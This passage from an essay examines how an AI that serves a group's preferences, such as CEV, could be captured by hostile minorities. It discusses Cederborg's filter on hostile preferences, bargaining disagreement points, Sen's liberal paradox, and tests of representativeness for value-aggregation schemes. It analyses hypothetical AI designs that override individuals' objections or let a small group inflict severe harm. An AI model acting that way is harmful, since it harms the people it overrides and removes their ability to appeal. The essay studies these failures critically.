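The disaster happens only if the fanatics will settle for less than their ideal outcome. If their values were the exact reverse of everyone else's, no deal could benefit both sides. The other 99% would then vote for their own ideal future and get it, because the option with the most votes wins. If the fanatics will settle for less, the 99% give up that future to avoid a lottery that would never have happened. Cederborg's fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. That seems plausible for people who believe in punishment, since most of them would presumably rather see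 some punishment happen than hold out for a slim chance of a more severe one.

Telling the delegates the truth would stop the fanatics, but it would also remove the majority's reason to compromise. Cederborg points out that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, and the animal-rights activists would lose their protection.

Extrapolation might also help, because some hatred would disappear if people knew more and understood themselves better. But if it failed for even one person in a million, a world of eight billion people would still have 8,000 fanatics.

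Yudkowsky accepted that Cederborg's argument was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from such a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Ignoring hostile preferences

Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about a person unless the preference shows concern for that person's welfare or the person would approve of the AI counting it. This rule protects everyone whose wishes the AI extrapolates.

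In Yudkowsky's example, the AI would now ignore the wish to create a hell. If the hostile 1% won the lottery, the worst they could do to everyone else would be to keep the whole future for themselves. For the other 99%,

value of the lottery = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The other 99% would refuse any deal worth less than 0.99 to them, so the hostile 1% could bargain for about 1% of the future, which is their fair share. The hostile 1% would also keep their votes on all matters that don't concern other people.

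Philosophers and economists had suggested similar filters long before. In the 1970s, the economist John Harsanyi wanted to leave sadism, envy and malice out of calculations of social welfare. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin worried about counting any preference about what other people should get, even a kind one, because people with many well-wishers would in effect be counted more than once. Cederborg's rule is closer to Harsanyi's, since it still counts kind preferences.

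### Which preferences are about someone?

An astronomer might want to remove the Earth's atmosphere to get a better view of the stars. He wishes nobody harm and may not have thought about other people at all. But if his plan is 100 times as bad for them as the best future is good, and people like him make up 1% of the population, the lottery is again worth −0.01. In his note, Yudkowsky warns about people like this, whose aims merely happen to be terrible for others, as well as people who want to harm others.

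Designers could treat any preference as being about Steve if acting on it would affect him. That would stop the astronomer, but it would also cover preferences about where to build a road, how much to tax petrol and whether to end inherited deafness. Steve could have all of these ignored unless they came from concern for him, and everyone else could do the same for preferences that affect them. The rule needs a boundary between these two readings. Cederborg says that nearly any common-sense reading would remove the threat in his example. That is probably true for fanatics who openly want people to suffer, but the astronomer and most political disagreements are harder cases.

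Deciding what counts as concern for someone's welfare is also difficult. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls believes he is acting out of concern for them. A good extrapolation might correct his beliefs about souls, but it can't settle every dispute about what is good for people. Many hearing people would sincerely want to end inherited deafness for the sake of deaf people and their children. Under Cederborg's rule, the AI could count that wish without Miriam's approval. If Miriam got to decide what counted as concern for her welfare, the exception would cover little that her right to approve didn't already cover. And if everyone had that power, the AI might have to ignore a doctor's wish to save a patient who is refusing treatment because of a delusion.

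Approval raises the problem of idealisation again, because Cederborg's statement that Steve "would approve" could refer to Steve as he is or to an extrapolated Steve. If the extrapolated Steve had come to share the fanatics' religion and thought he deserved his punishment, the AI could count the fanatics' wishes with that Steve's approval while the actual Steve begged it not to.

The rule also protects only people in the extrapolation base. The artificial slaves in Arbital's example don't exist yet, so wishes to own them would still count. For that case, Arbital suggests a different filter. If the people who contributed to the project would reject the first result, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of each person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. This would remove the would-be slave owners' influence, and probably the fanatics'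 too. It is harsher than Cederborg's rule because it can discard a person's reasonable wishes along with the cruel ones. It also applies only if the contributors object, so it does nothing if they accept the slavery.

### Rights against unanimous wishes

Any rule that protects people from each other's preferences faces a problem that Amartya Sen proved in a 1970 paper, often called the liberal paradox. Sen showed that if people can have any preferences, no voting rule can always give at least two people the final say over one private matter each, respect unanimous preferences, and avoid circular rankings, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

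His example is a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it go to waste unread.

| Comparison | What decides it | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it, or the prude does | The prude's right to choose his own reading | Nobody |
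| Nobody reads it, or the neighbour does | The neighbour's right to choose his own reading | The neighbour |
| The prude reads it, or the neighbour does | Both men prefer the same outcome | The prude |

So nobody reading the book is better than the prude reading it, the prude reading it is better than the neighbour reading it, and the neighbour reading it is better than nobody reading it. Whichever of these three outcomes the AI picks, another is better.

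If the AI ignores each man's wishes about what the other reads, Cederborg's rule breaks the circle. The neighbour reads the book and the prude doesn't. But both men would have preferred the prude to read it, so the AI has overridden a unanimous preference. The approval exception could prevent this, because each man could agree to let the other's wish count as part of a swap. The AI would then have to know which swaps they would accept.

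The welfare exception could bring the problem back. The prude may say that the book would corrupt his neighbour, and the neighbour may say that it would do the prude good. If the AI accepts both claims as concern for the other man's welfare, it counts every preference in the example, and those preferences again form a circle.

Sen's proof shows that, under Cederborg's remedy, the AI will sometimes choose something that everyone likes less than an available alternative. This drawback doesn't refute the remedy, and it seems well worth accepting to rule out a hell. People may be less willing to accept it in ordinary cases where they would all have been content to meddle.

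### Starting the bargaining somewhere else

Designers could also keep everyone's preferences and change what happens if the delegates fail to agree, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss using the worst outcome for each side, a random dictator (the lottery in Yudkowsky's example), or something outside the negotiation, such as doing nothing. They point out that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so the choice has to be judged by its results.

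They apply a standard formula called the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that makes the product of both sides' gains as large as possible. When the sides differ in size, each gain is raised to the power of that side's share. In Yudkowsky's example, the delegates would maximise

(gain of the 99%)^0.99 × (gain of the 1%)^0.01

where each gain is measured from the disagreement point. To see how much that point matters, suppose the two sides can divide the future in any proportion, and owning all of it is worth 1 to either side. Creating a hell is worth 2 to the hostile 1%. The table shows how much of the future the other 99% would keep.

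| Disagreement point | If hell is 100 times as bad | If hell is 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| The worst outcome for each side | 0% | 0% |
| Random dictator | 97% | 0% |
| Random dictator, hostile wishes ignored | 99% | 99% |
| No AI, worth 0 to both sides | 99% | 99% |

Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a qualification. With his numbers, the majority would be willing to give up the whole future, but under this formula they would keep 97% of it. They would keep 0% if the hostile side could make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, or if hell were bad enough. Losing everything is the outcome to worry about, because the AI may be able to imagine almost unlimited suffering.

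#### Giving everyone a veto

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes online as davidad, defends a limited version of the lottery. He says the random dictator should only choose among Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In effect, everyone can veto being harmed. If the comparison is with a world that has no superintelligence, the dictator can't have heretics tortured, because that would make them worse off.

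The veto creates a new problem if "worse off" means "gets less of what she prefers". Cederborg imagines Bob, who thinks it would be deeply wrong for a powerful AI to let heretics escape punishment. Bob would prefer no AI to one that spared them, whatever else it gave him. The heretics would prefer no AI to one that punished them. Nothing the AI could do would then be acceptable to everybody, so one man's views would prevent it from doing anything, even curing diseases.

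A reader of Cederborg's posts thinks that such people could often be persuaded to give up the harm they want in exchange for something else. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic can share 20 extra pieces of cake. Each heretic cares only about his own cake and avoiding torture. The fanatic likes seeing heretics tortured, gains one unit of value for each piece he gets, and loses one for each piece a heretic gets. If the fanatic gets 11 pieces and each heretic gets one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, each heretic gains 1, and nobody is tortured.

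This is a much better result than hell, but the fanatic has still gained from his spite. He would veto an equal division of two pieces each, because he would gain two units from his own pieces and lose 18 from watching the others eat. He would veto any division that gave him fewer than ten of the 20 pieces, whereas no amount of cake would get Bob to agree.

The veto works better if "worse off" refers to a person's own life and not to everything he has opinions about. Bob then couldn't claim that other people's happiness harmed him. But designers would again have to separate preferences about oneself from preferences about others, so the veto would need something like Cederborg's filter.

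#### Giving everyone a share

Another possibility is to divide the resources and let people do what they like with their share. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a similar idea for charity, in which a donor splits her money between causes in proportion to her confidence in the moral theories that recommend them. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

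Limiting hostile people to a fair share of the future isn't enough. Yudkowsky's note assumes that a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good. If the hostile 1% spend their 1% of the future on harming everyone else, the result for the others is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is the same figure as before, but the harm is now certain.

Shares therefore need protected spheres, areas of life in which each person decides and nobody else's resources can be used against her. Another reader made a suggestion like this to Cederborg, comparing the spheres to private property, homes and countries. The spheres would stop most of what the fanatics want to do. They would help less against harms that cross a boundary, such as the astronomer's plan for the atmosphere. They could also make things worse for anyone born into someone else's sphere, such as the children in a fanatic's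 home, who may be heretics too.

A protected sphere would not give Miriam what she wants either. Nobody would be allowed to alter her body, but other parents could still choose the treatment for their own children, and her community would shrink.

### Does the fault lie in any AI that serves a group?

Cederborg generalizes from his example to every "Group AI", his term for any AI that does what a group wants. This includes every version of CEV and an AI that follows majority votes, which Elon Musk once proposed. He argues that if the group has billions of members, Steve has no meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts other people's preferences about him. He considers this a decisive reason for almost anyone to oppose launching such an AI, even without knowing its details. He thinks giving people that influence is necessary for a safe design, but not sufficient.

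Cederborg is right that one vote among eight billion protects nobody. But people without influence over a decision aren't necessarily harmed by it. Most people have almost no influence over their country's criminal law, and most of them aren't tortured, partly because few of their fellow citizens want them to be. To show that every Group AI would be bad for Steve, Cederborg would need to estimate how many people would still want to hurt him after extrapolation, and how much power each procedure would give them. His example shows how much power one procedure would give them. That procedure gave a handful of people far too much power, which is a different problem from each individual having too little.

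The claim is also partly true by definition. A group can adopt a constitution that protects each member, and Adler's Unanimity Rule lets every member's idealised self block a change. Both look like ways of doing what a group wants. But Cederborg says an AI with his own filter would no longer count as a Group AI, and if every design that protects individuals is excluded this way, the only Group AIs left to criticise are those without such protections. The useful part of his claim is the test it suggests, which is to ask what Steve could do about other people's plans for him under each proposal.

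Cederborg returned to the argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). A reader replied that nobody is likely to build a Group AI first, because an AI that follows instructions would be easier to make and its makers would rather it served their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg answered that he hoped the reader was right but that it wasn't safe to assume so. Arbital recommends starting with a more limited AI and leaving CEV for later, so an obedient first system might only postpone the decision. Until then, the people giving the instructions could outweigh everyone else without a parliament, and if they were hostile, Steve would have no delegate to bargain for him.

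## What does representativeness require of any scheme?

In the parliamentary model, Steve has a delegate that bargains for him, but he didn't choose it and can't dismiss it. Most people wouldn't call a politician like that their representative. A statistician might still call the delegate representative, because its wishes match Steve's.

### Resembling people and acting for them

In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin set out four meanings of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises:

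- Descriptive representation is resemblance. A panel represents a town if its members are like the townspeople.
- Formal representation depends on rules. People authorise someone to act for them, for example by voting, and can hold that person to account afterwards.
- Substantive representation means acting in other people's interests.
- Symbolic representation exists when people accept someone as standing for them, as many do with a monarch.

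Quotas and weighting improve only the first kind, resemblance. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) gives an example from American farming of people who had the authority to speak for a group without resembling it. In 1862 a farming magazine asked its readers in every town to select a man of good judgment to estimate the local harvest. The new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These crop reporters spoke for their neighbours but weren't typical farmers, because the method was meant to find men who knew more than the others.

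By the 1920s the estimates had proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the reporters. The department began asking farmers only about their own farms, and eventually it selected the farms at random. The sample now resembled the country's farms, but nobody had chosen these farmers to speak for others. They could refuse to answer, but they had no say in how the government used the figures. People who rate chatbot answers are in much the same position, because even a perfectly representative sample of raters has no say in what the company does with the ratings.

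The statistical sense is ambiguous too. Some people call a sample representative if it is a miniature of the population. In the theory the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, a lopsided sample is acceptable if the researchers know everyone's chance of selection and can correct for it. Some machine-learning researchers mean by the word equal numbers from every group. Adding 100 deaf people to a sample of 1,000 makes it a worse miniature but covers deaf people better. Readers therefore learn little from a claim to have used "a representative sample" until the designers explain which sense they mean and which population.

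Anyone acting for other people must also decide whether to follow their wishes or his or her own judgment of their interests. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment and would betray them if he gave it up for their opinion. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee. CEV would make an AI something like a trustee, because it would act on what people would want after reflection, whatever they say now. But Burke's voters could vote him out. He supported several causes that were unpopular in Bristol, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election there because he was going to lose. People who disliked what their extrapolated selves wanted would have no such remedy once the AI had started.

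Pitkin thought that a representative may depart from people's wishes, but that those wishes must still be able to make a difference. An extrapolated Miriam doesn't meet this condition if the living Miriam can't affect how the AI uses the extrapolation. The political theorist Thomas Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, distinguishes acting for someone from portraying her as something. An AI that extrapolates Miriam portrays her as a woman who accepts the end of inherited deafness. Even if this portrayal is accurate, producing it is not the same as acting for her.

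### Whose objections matter?

A common answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in proportion to their stake. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder and accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages. They want a democratic process, such as a council that hears from experts, to set the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that designers could choose annotators from the people a harm would affect most.

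Under this answer, Miriam counts for more than a hearing person who has never thought about sign language. But many small stakes can outweigh a smaller number of large ones. Suppose 100,000 deaf people each have a stake of 50, and 10 million hearing people each have a stake of 1. The hearing side wins by 10 million to 5 million, though none of its members would lose much by giving way.

Another answer is that everyone subject to the system's power should have a say. If a tax office uses an AI to choose whom to audit, every taxpayer is subject to it, while a café owner who sells lunch to the auditors is only affected by it. This answer spares designers from having to measure anyone's stake, but it leaves out people who suffer from a decision without having to obey it. If the AI made the gene treatment compulsory, future parents would have a say because they would have to obey, but a deaf woman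 too old to have children would not, even though her language might die out.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an answer that doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. He holds that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he usually compares objections one person at a time. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in a television station's transmitter room, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. No viewer has a complaint as strong as his, so the station should rescue him however many people are watching.

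Miriam's complaint has to be compared with the strongest complaint on the other side, perhaps that of a parent who wanted her child to hear and couldn't get the treatment. Miriam might lose that comparison, so she doesn't have a veto, but she can't lose it just because more people side with the parent.

Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, explains why we can't require everyone's actual consent. In his example, you and a stranger, Black, are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either her life or your leg. If both of you had to agree, one refusal would make every option wrong. Parfit instead asks what each of you could rationally consent to if you knew the relevant facts. You could rationally accept losing a leg to save Black's life. If Black is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally accept dying to save your leg. The rescuers should therefore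 save Black, even if you refuse.

Parfit's test protects objectors less than it first seems to, because it requires only that Miriam *could* rationally agree, and a person can often rationally either agree or refuse. She might have good enough reasons to accept the end of inherited deafness and still not accept it. Parfit makes an exception for some acts, such as sex, where it matters enormously whether a person consents at the time. Losing a leg, by contrast, is about as bad whether or not you have changed your mind. Living in a society that an AI has redesigned against your will seems to fall somewhere between the two.

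#### Why a sample isn't enough

If an outcome has to be justifiable to each person, designers need to know about every serious complaint, including rare ones. Suppose one person in 100,000, or about 80,000 people worldwide, has a particular complaint. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them, and designers would need to sample about 300,000 people for a 95% chance. A survey would also mainly measure how many people object, but designers need to know why they object.

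In principle, designers could discover a complaint by imagining themselves in each person's position. But designers who can hear might never think of the loss of a sign language, or might think it trivial, so it's safer to let people come forward as well. A council does this when it puts a notice on a building before demolishing it. The people who reply are usually a poor sample of the town, but that doesn't matter, because one of them may know that a family still lives in the basement.

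An open invitation also attracts cranks and people with hostile aims. Someone has to decide which objections are reasonable, and Scanlon's theory has no formula for this, so his answer takes a lot of work to apply to every chatbot reply. Weighting people by their stakes is probably good enough for most everyday decisions, as long as designers also check for individual complaints when an AI could do severe or permanent harm.

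### Agreed norms instead of combined preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that designers shouldn't aim at combined preferences at all. They point out that raters in RLHF are usually judging whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. On this view, designers should aim at the standard and treat the ratings as evidence about how to meet it.

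Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people with an interest in an AI system negotiate standards suited to the system's job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should serve its user without harming others. People can agree on rules like these without agreeing on how to rank every possible future. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that no company or government has an incentive to build an AI that serves everyone's preferences impartially, but even selfish parties can gain from shared rules.

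Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy it, and a vote would then approve it. The writers whose work the model copied could object, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers might give them a veto. That seems reasonable, but someone first has to decide to give a veto to copyright owners and not to people who find the stories blasphemous.

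Negotiation also favours people with something to bargain with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly address this by preferring standards that designers can justify to each person, on grounds nobody could reasonably reject, to standards that merely benefit all sides. When the parties can't agree, the researchers would sometimes let an AI follow the norms that people *would* agree to. This saves a lot of time, but someone has to predict those norms, and absent parties can't correct the prediction.

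Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) build on this criticism in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute, and 91% didn't name a particular group of people whose values the AI should follow. Nobody can check whether a system represents the right people unless its designers have specified who those people are.

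The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. Smart and colleagues started from papers that cited four well-known works, at least three of which are about RLHF, so they were bound to find a lot of preferences. Two readers of the same paper agreed only 75% of the time on whether it defined value, which was not far above chance. Their two figures for how many studies reported the number of raters contradict each other, although both are low. But 91% is so high that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

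Smart and colleagues also describe a trend they call "alignment without humans", in which researchers replace human raters with language models because people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. They worry that this will remove ways to contest an AI's values. A human rater can refuse to answer a question or complain that it makes no sense, but a simulated rater could make that complaint only if its designers had allowed for it.

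### Can prediction replace participation?

If an AI could predict what everyone would say about a proposal, designers might wonder why they should bother to ask. Prediction could include people who never answer surveys, such as a night-shift worker with three children and no computer. It would also make some kinds of manipulation harder, since nobody can exaggerate an answer she never gives. (She could still change the behaviour that the AI uses to predict her.)

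Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that participation makes communities responsible for working out and explaining their values, which is easier for those that already have the organisations to do it. For example, a wealthy professional association can send a lawyer to every meeting, while migrant farm workers may not hear that a meeting is taking place.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge's work suggests another argument for prediction, because voters have less need to monitor a representative who already wants what they want. An AI that had learned everyone's values perfectly would be an extreme case of such a representative. But Mansbridge still expects the representative to explain her decisions, and voters to be able to remove her if necessary. These safeguards matter because voters can misjudge a representative, just as designers can misjudge what an AI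 has learned.

High accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose one person in 1,000 objects to a proposal. An AI that always predicts "no objection" will be right 99.9% of the time and will miss every objector. Designers should report the share of objectors that the AI finds, which in this case is zero. Li cites a study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own. If developers don't anticipate what such groups will ask for, an AI that learns from the developers' assumptions may not either.

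Even a perfect prediction doesn't give anyone authority. If your neighbour correctly predicts that you'd lend him your car and takes it without asking, you still have reason to be annoyed. Parfit notes that surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient who would have consented, but they rely on that prediction because they can't ask her. If she is awake, they have to ask, even if they are sure of the answer.

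Chasalow and Levy describe a historical case of people rejecting a statistical forecast of their lives. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers but paid them only two-thirds of the standard benefit. The insurers justified this with census figures showing higher death rates among Black Americans. Activists replied that figures shaped by slavery couldn't predict the lives of free people. Better data could have answered that objection, but the activists also argued that equal treatment was a right, whatever the figures showed. Several northern states passed laws against the practice.

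Prediction is most useful for finding people whom designers should talk to. If an AI predicts that deaf people will object to a plan, the plan's designers can ask them. Even when it predicts no objections, the designers should still give people a way to show that it is wrong.

### Six requirements and their tests

These arguments suggest six requirements. A reviewer could test each one without knowing which values are correct.

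| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A defined population | Pick ten people the AI might affect and use the published rules to decide whether each one counts | Reviewers disagree, or the rules just refer to "humanity" |
| Coverage of those with most to lose | List the groups facing severe harm and count the usable records from each | A group has no records, or one person stands for all of it |
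| Detection of objections | Include known objectors and follow their objections through every stage | Objections disappear and nobody can explain where or why |
| An answer to each serious complaint | Compare the strongest complaint against the plan with the strongest against each alternative | The only answer is that most people disagree with the objector |
| Authority | Find out who gave the operators their power and who can take it away | The operators appointed themselves, or nobody can remove them |
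| A working appeal | Submit a well-founded complaint and see whether it can change the result | The operators treat disagreement as proof that the person hasn't reflected enough |

A scheme could pass every test and still do something wrong, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person. The tests check whether people with serious objections would be heard.

Suppose a company advertises for volunteers and scans the brains of 1,000 adults while they consider possible futures. It builds a model of each person and uses it to extrapolate what that person would accept after fifty years of reflection. Its AI will carry out any plan that the models predict at least 95% of the volunteers would accept, and one such plan is to end inherited deafness.

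The company claims to represent humanity, but its data come from people who saw the advertisement, had a free afternoon and could safely enter a scanner. The only deaf participant thought she was taking part in a study, but the company now treats her brain data as representing deaf people everywhere. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls such a person an unwitting representative. The company has failed the first two tests, though it could do better with an honest description and much wider recruitment.

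To test detection, a reviewer asks the volunteers about the plan directly. Twenty object, but only four of the extrapolated models do. The reviewer then shows the other 16 volunteers the AI's reasons for predicting that they would change their minds. Ten withdraw their objections, which they had based on a false report that the treatment causes blindness. The other six still object after seeing all the reasons, so the company has been counting them as supporters based on a prediction that nobody can check.

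Restoring those six lowers the plan's support from 99.6% to 99%, still far above the threshold. Since counting them correctly wouldn't change the decision, the company also has to answer them by comparing the loss of a language and a community with what parents and children would lose under other plans, such as making the treatment optional and paying for sign-language schools. If its only reply is that the plan has 99% support among the models, it fails the fourth test.

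The company's authority comes from 1,000 consent forms. At most, these allow it to use the volunteers' recordings, and no volunteer can sign away someone else's say. Miriam was never scanned, so if she appeals, the company has no model of her to correct. However much it spent on scanners, to pass the last two tests the company would have to accept an outside body with the power to stop the plan, and it would have to carry out the plan slowly enough for an appeal to matter.
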